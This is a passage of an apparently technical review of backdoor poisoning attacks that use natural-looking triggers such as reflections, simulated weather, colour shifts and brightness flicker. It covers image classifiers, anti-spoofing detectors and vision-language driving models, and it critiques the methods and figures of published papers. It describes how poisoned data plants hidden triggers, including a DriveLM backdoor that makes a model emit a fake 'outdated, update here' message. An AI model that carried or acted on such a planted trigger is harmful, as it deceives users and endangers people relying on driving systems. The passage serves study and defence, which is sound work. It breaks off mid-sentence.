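The difference in poisoning rate is too small to explain the gap. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) repeated the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. About 75 mislabelled pictures (0.15% of the set) were enough for a very successful backdoor. Liu and colleagues had twice as many in the German sign set, which is less than a tenth the size of CIFAR-10.

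The labels are a better explanation. Liu and colleagues list BadNets as an attack that changes labels, and they say they used the default settings of each earlier paper. But they give a single poisoning rate for all four attacks, defined as 20% of the images in the target class, and those images have no label to change. If they put the squares on correctly labelled pictures, the network could have ignored the squares, which is the usual problem with clean-label poisoning. Their appendix describes the settings of the other two rival attacks but not those of BadNets, so it is unclear whether they changed the labels.

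The success rates support the same conclusion. With the ResNet-34, BadNets scored 11.40% on the Belgian set and 15.77% on the object set, where the target class makes up about 11.6% and 16.4% of the training pictures. If the test sets have a similar mix of classes, a network with no backdoor would score about the same just by recognising the target class. And if the poisoned pictures had been mislabelled, the 406 in the object set should have worked better than the 30 in the face set, but BadNets did best on the faces, at 42.86%.

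The size of the squares is unlikely to explain BadNets' poor results. In *TrojanZoo* (2020), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, BadNets reached a success rate of 90.0% on ten ImageNet classes with an opaque patch 3 pixels wide on pictures 224 pixels wide. Unlike in Liu and colleagues' experiments, however, the attacker relabelled the poisoned pictures. Random cropping during training could have cut the corner off some of the pictures of signs and faces, but Liu and colleagues do not mention cropping the pictures of objects, on which BadNets had nearly its worst results.

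So the lead over BadNets probably comes mostly from how Liu and colleagues labelled the pictures. It doesn't show that a reflection is a stronger trigger than a square. The other two attacks are a fairer comparison because they were designed for clean labels. One adds computed noise and a corner pattern to the target-class pictures, so that the network has trouble recognising them and relies on the pattern instead. The other lays faint wavy stripes over the picture. Refool beat the better of the two by 14 points on the German signs, 34 on the Belgian and 28 on the Chinese, but by less than 3 on the faces.

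### Reruns of the attack

Other researchers have since used Refool as one of several attacks to test their defences. The attack success rates they measured before applying any defence help check the original result, although all of them come from composite images.

*Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) used the code released by Liu and colleagues to attack a German traffic-sign classifier, a 16-layer WideResNet much smaller than the original ResNet-34. With 8% of the images poisoned, the attack success rate was 95.16% and clean accuracy was 82.38%. This confirms that the attack works on another network, but not independently, because Xingjun Ma is an author of both papers.

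A separate group reported an even higher attack success rate in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (2022). The researchers followed the original formula to attack CIFAR-10, again poisoning 8% of the images and using the same small WideResNet. The network assigned every test image with a reflection to the target class, and its clean accuracy was 82.22%. Neither paper gives the accuracy of the same network trained without poisoned images, so we can't tell how much the poisoning lowered accuracy.

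Neither paper makes clear what the 8% refers to. If it is a share of the whole training set and the labels stayed correct, 4,000 of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures in the target class had a reflection, four times the share in the original experiments, and a success rate of 100% would be unremarkable. If it is a share of the target class, only 400 pictures had one, and the same success rate would be more impressive than any result in the original paper.

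CIFAR-10 pictures are also only 32 pixels wide. The original ghosts have a gap of 3 to 8 pixels between the two copies, which is hardly visible in a picture 224 pixels wide but up to a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture. If the researchers kept those settings, the trigger would have been a coarse smear, easier to learn and less like a window reflection than the original.

The reruns support the claim that Refool works, but give much less support to the claim that it works better than other attacks. In the 2021 paper, the other five attacks all reached at least 99% on CIFAR-10, above Refool's 95.16% on the signs. In the 2022 paper, Refool tied at 100% with BadNets, which this time used relabelled pictures. The clean-label attack with computed noise reached 99.21% in the first paper and 45.94% in the second, on the same data with the same type of network. Since one attack's result can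 differ by more than 50 points between two labs, a 14-point lead in a single paper is weak evidence about which trigger is stronger.

The reflection attack did much worse in *TrojanZoo*, which used a quite different test where the reflection had to fit into a small patch. With a patch 3 pixels wide and 80% transparent, the success rate was 52.1% on CIFAR-10 and 42.8% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Another table in the paper gives 79.2% for what seems to be the same CIFAR-10 test, so the exact figure is uncertain. On the ten ImageNet classes, an opaque patch 3 pixels wide reached 94.6%, while a larger patch that was 80% transparent reached 11.2%, about what guessing would give.

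A reflection 3 pixels wide is hardly recognisable as a reflection, so these results should not count as a failure to reproduce Refool. When the patch grew from 2 to 5 pixels across, the success rate of the reflection attack rose by more than 30 percentage points, while most of the other attacks gained less than 10. A faint reflection seems to need a large area to work, so Refool's strength may come from covering the whole frame.

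### What the networks learned

The test reflections came from the same 200 pictures as the training reflections, so a network might have memorised those pictures, especially since each poisoned image was repeated about 200 times during training.

The small number of poisoned images makes it unlikely that the network recognised only the reflection pictures it had seen in training. The Chinese sign classifier trained on about 18 reflections, so at least 91% of the pool of 200 pictures was new to it at test time. The attack succeeded on 91.70% of test images, whereas a network that recognised only the pictures it had seen would have succeeded on roughly one in ten, or one in seven counting images that already belong to the target class.

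The other datasets fit this too. With random draws, we would expect the face classifier to have been trained on about 14% of the pool, the German sign classifier on 53% and the object classifier on 87%. Their success rates were 81.30%, 91.67% and 82.11%. If the attack relied on the networks memorizing particular pictures, success should rise with the share of the pool used in training, and it doesn't. We calculated these shares from the published sizes of the training sets. If Liu and colleagues added the reflections after making cropped and rotated copies of the signs and faces, the shares for those networks may be higher.

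So the networks probably learned something that the 200 reflections have in common. On the Chinese signs, this makes the experiment closer to a grade 2 test, with unseen trigger images, than to a grade 1 test. But the unseen images had all passed the same selection, so they may share qualities that most pictures lack, such as one large bright object on a dark background. If the networks respond to those qualities, a reflection of a dull street might fail to trigger the backdoor.

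The networks may also have learned a by-product of the formula. Refool adds the reflection without dimming the clean picture, so a composite is never darker than the original. At an intensity of 0.225, the middle of the range for sharp reflections, a reflected picture with an average value of 0.45 brightens the image by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Brightness can't be the whole explanation, because road signs in sun and shade differ by far more than that, and a network that sent every bright picture to the target class would have lost much more clean accuracy. The formula also turns black areas grey wherever the reflection is bright, pushes highlights to the maximum value so that they lose detail, and adds a second set of edges across the first. Any of these effects could be the cue, and some would also appear in a photograph taken through real glass, though in different proportions.

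Liu and colleagues used Grad-CAM to compute heat maps of the image regions that contributed most to the networks' answers. With the two rival clean-label attacks, the hot regions moved away from the face or sign, or broke up into stripes. With Refool they moved only slightly, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of stealth. The small shift also fits a cue that is spread over the whole frame, since the network could then detect it in the area of the sign itself. But they show these maps for only two pictures, and a heat map locates a cue without identifying it.

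Each possible answer has a drawback for the attacker. If the networks learned to detect reflections in general, ordinary reflections would often activate the backdoor by accident. Clean accuracy stayed high, but this is weak evidence against accidental activation because the paper does not report how many clean test pictures contained a reflection. If the networks learned only the qualities of the 200 chosen pictures or the traces left by the formula, accidental activation would be rare, but a real reflection might not work as a trigger.

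A few simple tests, none of which needs a camera or a pane of glass, would have narrowed this down. The contest left 4,800 pictures unused, and Liu and colleagues could have added some of them to the test images to see whether the success rate stayed as high. They could also have brightened the test images without adding a reflection, or added the reflection as light instead of as stored pixel values.

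## Experiments with simulated rain, fog and lighting changes

A reflection adds new shapes to a photograph, which a network can learn to detect. Fog and evening light add almost no shapes, but they change brightness, contrast and colour. These already vary considerably between photographs, so a network may have trouble distinguishing the trigger from ordinary variation. Researchers have still reached high success rates with such triggers, though almost entirely on composite images. It is often unclear whether the network learned the effect itself or some simpler by-product of the software used to add it.

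### Weather and time of day

The raindrop backdoor attack (RDBA), published in *Security and Communication Networks* in 2022, uses water drops as the trigger. Results from such an experiment apply better to real rain if the simulated drops bend light from the scene behind them, as real drops do.

*WBA* (2026) describes a weather backdoor for semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or pedestrian. The attacker chooses a victim class and a target class, and simulated weather makes the network label the victim class as the target class. The paper reports a high success rate across several choices of classes and weather, with only a small portion of the training data poisoned.

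Few, if any, poisoning studies appear to use fog alone, snow or a cast shadow as the trigger for an image classifier.

Recent work on driving tends to treat weather as a disturbance that some other trigger has to withstand. *BadDreamer* (2026), an attack on video models for self-driving cars, uses a delivery rider in a yellow jacket as its trigger. The researchers placed the rider in sunny, cloudy, rainy and night-time clips and matched the highlights and shadows to each scene, partly so that the backdoor would not depend on one kind of light. If every poisoned clip were sunny, sunshine could become part of the trigger.

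*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) uses the movements of nearby vehicles as the trigger and repeats the attack in simulated fog and rain. The fog sets 5% of the car's laser-scanner readings to zero, and the rain lowers the friction between tyres and road from 0.9 to 0.5. The backdoor still worked, but neither condition changes any images, so the tests don't show whether the sight of rain could activate a backdoor.

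*Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studies time of day in more detail, using the look of a sunset as the trigger. The researchers trained a CycleGAN, a network that learns to redraw pictures from one collection in the style of another without matched pairs. One collection held 250 photographs with a low sun, and the other held a tenth of the images from each class the classifier had to recognise. The trained generator makes an ordinary picture appear to show the same scene at sunset. The researchers labelled these generated pictures as the target class.

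Training a classifier on the composites in the usual way produced a working backdoor, but a plain colour filter that made pictures purplish could also activate it. All the generated sunsets shared this tint, and learning the tint was enough to bring the training error down, so the network did not have to learn more complex features of a sunset.

Cheng and colleagues got past the tint by repeating four steps:

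1. They trained the classifier on poisoned images until the success rate and the clean accuracy were both high.
2. They compared each neuron's activity on clean pictures and on the sunset versions, and marked the neurons that differed most.
3. They trained a second generator to alter clean pictures so that they excited the marked neurons. These pictures contained the simple cue, such as the purple tint.
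4. They added the altered pictures to the training set with their correct labels and trained the classifier again.

With purplish pictures now correctly labelled, the network can't lower its error by relying on the tint and has to find subtler features of the generated sunsets. Cheng and colleagues report high success rates and a negligible loss of clean accuracy over nine classifiers. But the procedure requires control of the training, so an attacker who can only add pictures to the dataset can't correct what the network learns. Nor can they tell from a high success rate on composites whether the network has learned the sunset or only the purple tint.

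### One colour shift over the whole picture

In *Color Backdoor* (2023), Jiang, Li and colleagues made a colour change the trigger from the start. They describe each pixel p by three numbers and add the same three numbers t to every pixel:

p′ = p + t = (p₁ + t₁, p₂ + t₂, p₃ + t₃)

The numbers can be red, green and blue values or coordinates in another colour system. The main results use LUV, in which L is lightness and U and V describe colour. A small shift may be too faint for the network to pick up, but a large one makes the picture look wrong, so the researchers search for the shift that a network learns most easily while the picture still looks natural.

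To score a shift, the attacker applies it to the poisoned images, trains a stand-in network for a few passes, and measures the network's error on those images. A low error means the network is learning the trigger quickly. This is much faster than training a network fully, and the attacker doesn't need to know which network the victim will use.

Three standard measures limit the visible change. PSNR is based on the differences between pixel values, SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and LPIPS compares the responses of a trained network to the two pictures. Each has a threshold, and the search minimises

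O(t) = L_b(t) + w₁e₁(t) + w₂e₂(t) + w₃e₃(t)

where L_b is the stand-in network's error on the poisoned images and e_j is the amount by which the shift breaks the j-th limit, or zero if it stays within it. The weights w_j are supposed to balance the three limits, but as printed they do the opposite. Each weight grows with the total violation of its limit. PSNR comes in decibels, while the other two measures usually lie between 0 and 1, so a violation of the PSNR limit tends to be a larger number already and then gets the largest weight as well. This probably does little harm, because the search always prefers a shift within all the limits to one that breaks any of them.

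The search uses particle swarm optimisation, starting with a group of random three-dimensional shifts as candidates. In each round, a candidate's next step combines its previous motion with pulls towards its own best position so far and the best position reached by any candidate.

Jiang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training images and relabelled them as the first class in each dataset, so this is dirty-label poisoning. These are their results on composites, with the same shift in training and testing:

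| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy, honest model | Clean accuracy, poisoned model | Attack success rate | Success rate with a random shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 89.77% | 97.55% | 92.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 66.86% | 65.86% | 96.27% | 83.54% |
| German signs (GTSRB) | VGG16 | 93.33% | 93.36% | 99.70% | 91.33% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 71.67% | 69.11% | 98.16% | 87.09% |

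The last column shows the results for a random shift. Liu and colleagues left out the equivalent comparison on most of their datasets when they selected reflections. A random shift works on at least 84% of test images, and the swarm search adds 6 to 13 percentage points. An exhaustive grid search did slightly better than the swarm on three of the four datasets but took about three times as long.

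If the 5% is a share of the whole training set, as the description suggests, poisoned images make up a large share of the target class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training pictures per class, and 5% of the set is 2,500, so about five in six of the pictures labelled as the target would show something else. With 3% poisoned, the success rate was still between 93% and 97%. At 10% it was above 98% on every dataset, but clean accuracy on the German signs fell to 87.60%.

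Jiang and colleagues also processed the CIFAR-10 images before classification, to see which triggers would survive:

| Trigger | No processing | Retraining and processing with augmented images | Shrinking by 2 pixels and padding | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour shift | 97.55% | 87.64% | 93.61% | 96.89% |
| Reflection (Refool) | 92.47% | 86.37% | 93.51% | 44.57% |
| Photo filter | 99.14% | 85.56% | 92.57% | 23.16% |
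| Small patch (BadNets) | 99.98% | 54.64% | 75.20% | 41.56% |

JPEG compression discards fine detail but keeps the average colour of each small block of pixels quite accurately. A uniform colour shift survives because it changes all of those averages. On a picture 32 pixels wide, much of a reflection is fine detail, so a reflection trigger might survive compression better on larger pictures. Compression at this size also reduces accuracy on clean pictures, from 89.77% to 81.78% for the colour-backdoored network.

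In another test, the researchers added a random colour shift of up to 0.1 in each component to the test images and repeated this 50 times. The attack's success rate dropped sharply in some runs and stayed high or rose in others. The defence worked only when the random shift ran in the opposite direction to the trigger and cancelled it, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger's direction can't rely on it.

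The shift also differs from a real change of light. Brighter light multiplies the light from each surface, so black objects stay nearly black, but adding a constant to the lightness turns black into dark grey, which looks more like haze or a faded print. A network could detect such a shift from the darkest parts of the picture, and a coloured lamp might not leave the same trace.

### Brightness that varies over time

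In video, an attacker can also use a regular rhythm of brightness changes as the trigger, since such a rhythm rarely occurs by chance. In *Luminance-based video backdoor attack against anti-spoofing rebroadcast detection*, Bhalerao, Kallas and colleagues (2019) attacked a face-login security check that decides whether the camera is filming a live person or a recording of that person, for example on a phone held up to the lens. The attacker wants such a recording, called a rebroadcast, to pass as live.

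The trigger multiplies every pixel in frame j by

1 − Δ + Δ·sin(2πωj/F)

where F is the number of frames per second, ω is the number of cycles per second and Δ is the strength. At Δ = 0.1, the pixel values move between 80% and 100% of the original. Bhalerao and colleagues multiply stored pixel values, but this causes less trouble than adding them, because multiplying the stored value by 0.8 amounts to multiplying the light by 0.8^2.2, or about 0.61. The result is a fair imitation of a lamp that slowly dims and brightens.

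The data were 1,300 short clips of 50 people, cut into 12-frame sequences of about a second each. In the dirty-label version, the researchers added the rhythm to some of the rebroadcast sequences and relabelled them as live, so the poisoning rate is a share of the rebroadcast class. A rate of 3% was enough for a successful attack, especially when the rhythm was stronger at test time than in training. At a 20% poisoning rate and Δ = 0.2, rhythms of four cycles per second or faster succeeded 100% of the time.

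The unpoisoned network misclassified 1.2% of live sequences and 3.5% of rebroadcasts. Bhalerao and colleagues give no clean accuracy for the poisoned networks, so the backdoor's effect on clean accuracy is unknown. Strong flicker also caused the unpoisoned network to classify some rebroadcasts as live. With only two classes, every misclassified rebroadcast counts as a successful attack, so part of the success rate at high flicker strengths may be unrelated to the backdoor.

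Clean labels made the attack much harder. The researchers had to poison at least 20% of the live videos before the attack succeeded more often than it did against a network trained on unpoisoned data. Even when they poisoned half of the live videos and made the trigger three times as strong at test time as in training, the success rate was only a little over 50%.

In *A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022) improved on this by choosing the videos more carefully. They first trained a stand-in network and then poisoned the live videos to which it gave the lowest probability of being live. Such videos give a network little other evidence for the correct label, so learning the trigger helps it more. In a second version, they also added faint computed noise to hide some of the remaining evidence.

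Their trigger varies only the blue channel, because people are less sensitive to blue light. During training, the blue values alternated from one frame to the next between 100% and 86% of the original. At test time, the attacker can afford a more visible flicker. The table gives the success rates on composites with the strongest one, which lowers blue to 40% in every other frame:

| Share of live videos poisoned | Random videos | Hardest videos | Hardest videos with added noise |
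|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.41% | 5.20% | 5.70% |
| 20% | 4.97% | 48.21% | 25.28% |
| 30% | 4.90% | 79.18% | 99.35% |
| 40% | 6.84% | 97.61% | 98.81% |
| 50% | 27.21% | 100% | 99.06% |

The training set had 410 live videos, so a 30% poisoning rate means 123 poisoned videos, or about 8% of the whole set. At that rate, clean accuracy was 97.63% with the hardest videos and 96.66% with added noise, compared with about 99% for a network without the backdoor. The attack also worked on a second, quite different network, with success rates around 99%. Guo and colleagues say this network lost less than 5% of its clean accuracy at poisoning rates up to 40%, but one of the clean accuracies they report in that range is 93.24%, nearly six points below the 99% of the network without the backdoor.

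These are very good results for clean labels, but the attacker needs much more access than usual. Finding the hardest videos requires seeing all or most of the victim's training data. Someone who contributes a few clips may see only those clips, and could then achieve only the results in the first column.

### Augmentation and real weather in the training set

Most training programs use data augmentation, randomly altering pictures to make the network less sensitive to irrelevant changes. They often make pictures brighter, darker, warmer or cooler. Because clean pictures with these changes keep their correct labels, the network learns to ignore changes like those in a lighting trigger.

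A small calculation suggests that augmentation is only part of what makes a brightness trigger hard to detect. Suppose a trigger raises a picture's average brightness by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average brightness of ordinary pictures follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. Given equal numbers of clean and triggered pictures, a network that used only average brightness could tell them apart at most 63% of the time. Randomly brightening or darkening each training picture by up to 0.20 lowers this only to about 60%, because ordinary pictures already vary so much in brightness. Success rates above 90% with a modest shift therefore suggest that networks use finer evidence, such as greyish blacks or unusual combinations of colours, which ordinary augmentation may leave intact.

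Jiang and colleagues tested the attack against augmentation by varying hue and saturation by up to 30% during training, and repeated it in six colour systems. With the LUV trigger, the success rate fell from 97.55% to 91.09% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.27% to 88.32% on CIFAR-100. The weakest trigger, a shift of hue, saturation and brightness, had success rates of 81.62% on CIFAR-10 and 80.43% on CIFAR-100, which makes sense because the augmentation scrambles two of its three components. The backdoor therefore survives this kind of augmentation, but is somewhat less effective. However, the researchers did not vary brightness, and a network could have relied on it. A stricter test would vary all three components by more than the size of the shift.

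In a related experiment, Bhalerao and colleagues added their rhythm to videos at test time and then simulated changes in gamma and white balance. Changing the gamma lowered the success rate slightly, while changing the white balance raised it slightly because it stretched the changes in brightness. A rhythm is well protected against such changes because, although many things can make a picture bright, few ordinary causes make it brighten and darken once a second.

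Weather triggers pose a further problem because many training sets already contain real weather. For example, a set of 50,000 pictures might include 1,000 that show real fog and have correct labels spread over many classes. An attacker adds simulated fog to 500 others and relabels them as the target class. Only about a third of the 1,500 foggy pictures then have the target label, so a network that predicted the target class whenever fog appeared would be wrong on most of them. The network can lower its error by learning what distinguishes the simulated fog from the real fog, such as a blue tint or a haze that doesn't thicken with distance. The attack would then succeed on composites but fail in real fog. The four-step procedure of Cheng and colleagues deliberately uses the same mechanism, with correctly labelled purple pictures that push the network away from the purple tint.

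An attacker would therefore do best with weather that is rare in the training set. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) supports this in a different setting. Generated images of hats, pasted onto pictures of cats, worked as a trigger in an ImageNet classifier even though hats also occur naturally in that dataset. The paper also describes triggers that nobody planted. For example, adding antlers to pictures of other things makes some networks more likely to classify them as deer, because antlers appear with deer in the training set. Similarly, if most of the foggy pictures in a training set showed ships, a network might learn to associate fog with ships without any attacker.

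The result may not carry over to fog, however, because fog alters the whole picture, whereas hats and antlers are separate objects. A direct test would hold the number of poisoned pictures fixed, add increasing numbers of correctly labelled photographs of real fog, and measure the success rate at each step on both simulated and real fog. No such experiment seems to have been published.

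## Reflection triggers in vision-language models for driving

An attacker can only make a classifier return the wrong label, but a vision-language model answers in sentences, which an attacker can also make longer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, tried this with models that answer questions about driving scenes, using reflections as the trigger. They are a different group from the Refool researchers but use the same method to add reflections, all of which are composites.

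### Delay as the goal of an attack

A vision-language model takes one or more images and a question, and writes an answer. In driving, the question might be whether a pedestrian is about to cross or what the car should do next. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and runs a round of computation for each, so longer answers take longer to arrive. *SlowBA* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.81 between response length and response time in a model that operates computer screens.

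Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, survey attacks of this kind, which they call latency attacks. The answer may still be correct, so a check that looks only at correctness can miss the attack. Whether the delay does any harm depends on the rest of the system. If writing the answer normally takes a share f of the total time T, and the attack makes that step A times as long, the total time grows by a factor of

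1 + f(A − 1)

The system misses a deadline D only if the answer becomes longer by a factor A greater than 1 + (D/T − 1)/f. Suppose a car's computer normally needs 1 second (T), spends 80% of that time writing the answer (f), and has to finish within 1.5 seconds (D). It misses the deadline only if the answer becomes more than about 1.6 times as long.

Some driving models do not need to finish generating text before they act. *TacitVLA* (2026) describes a model that is trained on written reasoning, but its action component never reads the reasoning the model writes for the current decision. Longer text would probably not delay that model's steering.

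### The DriveLM experiment

DriveLM is a public collection of driving scenes with questions and answers. Each scene has six photographs from cameras that together cover every direction around the car. Liu, Wang and colleagues used 60% of the data for training and 40% for testing. They took pictures of people, bicycles, cars, motorbikes, buses and birds from PASCAL VOC, which also supplied Refool's reflections, and added them to the front photograph at an intensity between 0.1 and 0.3. They poisoned 10% of the whole training set.

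In the poisoned examples, one of two texts comes before the correct answer. One is an announcement of a funny story, followed by the story itself. The other is a short claim that the model is outdated, with an address for an update. This resembles dirty-label poisoning, although the correct answer remains at the end.

They fine-tuned two existing models on this data, which means training them a little further for a new task. Qwen2-VL has 2 billion adjustable weights and made three passes over the data. LLaMA-Adapter has 7 billion and made five. The attack success rate here is the share of test inputs with the reflection for which the model produced the added text:

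| Reflected object | Qwen2-VL, story | Qwen2-VL, update message | LLaMA-Adapter, story | LLaMA-Adapter, update message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4.48% | 45.79% | 24.04% | 21.65% |
| Bus | 0.03% | 19.49% | 13.37% | 28.91% |
| Bicycle | 21.53% | 38.51% | 24.04% | 42.91% |
| Motorbike | 5.75% | 12.28% | 28.05% | 41.94% |
| Bird | 0.10% | 43.11% | 14.03% | 32.00% |
| Person | 0.00% | 35.66% | 22.58% | 35.75% |
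| Mean of the six | 5.3% | 32.5% | 21.0% | 33.9% |

The update message worked better than the story in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The choice of object also mattered, but not consistently. With the update message, the car was the best trigger for Qwen2-VL but the worst for LLaMA-Adapter, and the motorbike was the worst for Qwen2-VL but nearly the best for LLaMA-Adapter.

Some of this may be variation between training runs. Liu, Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the quality of the answers. Qwen2-VL scored 71.40 with the bus and the story but 53.52 with the person and the story. The backdoor almost never worked in either case, so the added text can't explain the difference in scores.

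The paper's discussion also swaps the two models' bicycle results from the table, listing 42.91% for Qwen2-VL and 38.51% for LLaMA-Adapter. It uses the swapped figures as its first example of Qwen2-VL responding more strongly, but LLaMA-Adapter has the higher success rate in 10 of the table's 12 cases.

### Why the rates are so much lower than for classifiers

Refool reached 75% to 92% on classifiers after poisoning less than 4% of the training images, while the best result here is 45.79% after poisoning 10%. The gap could be partly because the reflection appears in only one of six photographs, the models saw each poisoned example three or five times instead of about 200, and nobody selected the reflections for effectiveness.

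The way these models write may matter as well. In training, the model learns to predict each token from the images, the question and the tokens before it, by minimising

L = −Σ log P(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, x)

where x is the input and y_t is the token at position t. If the added text is always the same, the model can continue it from the text alone once it has written the first few words. The reflection is needed mainly at the very beginning, when the model either starts the story or starts the answer.

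At a poisoning rate of 10%, a model that cannot see the reflection should give the story odds of about 1 to 9. If the model always writes the most probable token, the reflection has to make the story roughly nine times as likely before the model will start it. At a 5% poisoning rate it has to make it 19 times as likely, and at 20% only four times. A faint reflection could easily fall short at the lower rates, and the results for LLaMA-Adapter fit this explanation:

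| Share of training images poisoned | Bicycle | Car |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.87% | 0.68% |
| 10%, story | 24.04% | 24.04% |
| 10%, update message | 42.91% | 21.65% |
| 15% | 62.71% | 50.81% |
| 20% | 70.92% | 61.15% |

The rows for 5%, 15% and 20% have one figure per object because the paper prints identical results for both texts, down to the second decimal of the quality scores. Two separately trained models are unlikely to match that closely, so the paper probably prints one set of results twice. The steep rise is still believable, since both objects show it. But an attacker who can poison only 5% of the data has almost no success, and altering a fifth of a driving dataset requires a great deal of access.

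Other models choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Such a model could learn nothing about reflections and still start the story in about 10% of its answers, with or without a trigger. Qwen2-VL's 12.28% for motorbikes may therefore be very little evidence that it learned the trigger. Liu, Wang and colleagues do not report how often each poisoned model produces the added text on clean images, which would settle the question. They also give no scores for a model fine-tuned on unpoisoned data, so it is hard to judge their claim that the backdoor does not noticeably harm normal performance.

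### How much delay the attack caused

Liu, Wang and colleagues measured the delay in words, not seconds. In their main example, LLaMA-Adapter with the motorbike and the story, answers averaged 176.7 words on clean images and 228.8 with the reflection, an increase of 52 words, or 29%. By the formula above, with writing taking 80% of the total time, the whole system would slow down by about 24%.

The story appeared in only 28.05% of the answers, so the average doesn't show how unevenly the extra length was distributed. If those answers account for the whole increase, each was about 186 words longer, roughly double the normal length. A car that relied on this model would usually get its answer on time but sometimes very late.

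Answers to clean images average 176.7 words, which is strangely long given that the paper illustrates normal behaviour with a concise answer. The model may be wordy, or it may have been producing stories for clean images too. Either way, a car whose brakes waited for these answers would be dangerous even without an attack. At an assumed 50 tokens a second and 1.3 tokens a word, a clean answer takes 4.6 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 64 metres. The reflection adds another 1.4 seconds, or 19 metres.

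The update message causes even less delay. As quoted in the paper, it is ten words long, so it would add only ten words to an average answer even if the attack worked every time. Although it hardly slows the model down, it has the highest success rate at a 10% poisoning rate, 45.79%. This shows that a reflection can make a model produce a chosen sentence, which may be a more serious problem than the delay.

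An attacker who mainly wanted delay could train for it more directly. Gu, Gao and colleagues describe a poisoning attack on language models in which the trigger makes the model write without stopping. It succeeded 100% of the time with less than 1% of the data poisoned. A token limit would end such output and also bound the delay from the reflection attack. But in the reflection attack the story comes before the answer, so a tight limit could cut off the answer the car needs.

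Their survey also covers many latency attacks on the software that detects and tracks objects for self-driving cars. Among attacks on robot and driving models that combine images with language, they count only the DriveLM study as a latency attack, because it measured an increase in the model's output and not just a failure to act. The models in that study answered questions about stored photographs, without a vehicle or driving simulator.

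### Other cameras and other objects

Liu, Wang and colleagues also trained several versions of LLaMA-Adapter, each with the reflection in a different camera's images. For nearly every object, the attack succeeded most often when the reflection was in the front camera's images. The researchers suggest that the model relies most on the front view when it answers questions about driving.

A backdoor trained on one camera often worked on another. In the paper's example, a model trained with reflections in the front view had a success rate of 43.11% when the reflection appeared in that view and 37.26% when it appeared in the back view. A model trained with reflections in the back view rarely responded to one in the front view. It is unclear which model produced these figures. The paper states that the tests used LLaMA-Adapter, but 43.11% matches Qwen2-VL's result for birds and none of LLaMA-Adapter's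 main results.

The backdoor transferred less well between objects. A model trained on reflected bicycles often responded to reflected motorbikes, and vice versa, but much less often to reflections of objects that looked quite different. Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned a somewhat general link between an unusual reflection and a long answer. The weak transfer between unlike objects suggests that much of what they learned was the object's shape. An attacker on a real road might then need a bicycle's reflection in the camera's view, rather than just glare from the sky.

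The paper motivates the trigger with reflections from glass, metal and water, but the formula lays a second picture over the whole photograph. This imitates a reflection in a pane of glass between the camera and the road, such as a windscreen. None of these tests covers reflections confined to a single object, such as a puddle or a polished car door.

### Later work on driving and robot models

No later study appears to have used a reflection or simulated weather as a backdoor trigger in a vision-language or robot-control model. The closest is *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which used an image generator to add graffiti to walls in driving scenes. The trigger also includes a question translated from English into another language, such as Chinese, and the backdoor is meant to activate only when both the graffiti and the translated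 question are present. Averaged over poisoning rates of 2.5%, 5% and 10%, the attack succeeded 86.67% of the time on the smaller of two driving models and 90.00% on the larger, with false positive rates of 0.19% and 0.00%.

These rates are about twice the best rates for reflections at 10% poisoning, but the translated question probably accounts for much of the difference, because a model can tell Chinese from English far more easily than it can detect a faint bicycle in one of six photographs. Graffiti is also part of the scene rather than an optical effect.

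Most of the other attacks use objects. *Physical Backdoor Attack Can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* uses objects such as a red balloon to cause sudden acceleration. In *BadDreamer*, the trigger is a delivery rider who vanishes from the frames the model predicts, so the car may plan a path through him. *FlowHijack* (2026) makes a robot arm misbehave when it sees an inverted cup or an open drawer, and *AttackVLA* (2025) combines an object placed in view with a phrase in the instruction. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) includes a trigger closer to a natural effect, a patch of mud, but it targets a lane detector that does not use language.

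Outside driving, Li and colleagues planted a delay backdoor in models that operate computer screens, with pop-up windows as the trigger. They first trained the model on long-winded reasoning that ended in the correct action. They then rewarded long responses when a pop-up was present and penalised them when there was none. The penalty discourages the model from rambling on clean inputs, a problem the DriveLM study leaves open.

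Rain and reflections can also mislead models that have not been poisoned. *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test-time attack that searches for simulated rain to mislead ordinary vision-language models. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) reports that placing mirrors in view of five robot-control systems with no backdoor lowered their average success rates by between 10.8 and 56.7 percentage points. Two of the systems were also tested on real robots and showed a similar trend. A reflection might likewise lengthen the answers of a driving model without a backdoor, for example if the model describes the faint reflection of a motorbike, so the backdoor may not account for all 52 extra words in the DriveLM example.

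## What human inspectors see and miss

The attacks described so far work only if the altered images get past the people who collect and check the training data. An altered image can escape notice because the change is too small to see or because it has an innocent explanation. Jiang and colleagues point out that an image with an invisible trigger has to stay close to the original, while one with a natural trigger only has to look ordinary. Researchers still often judge reflections and other natural triggers by how close the altered images are to the originals.

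### Similarity scores

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the pixel values of two images, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same quantity in decibels:

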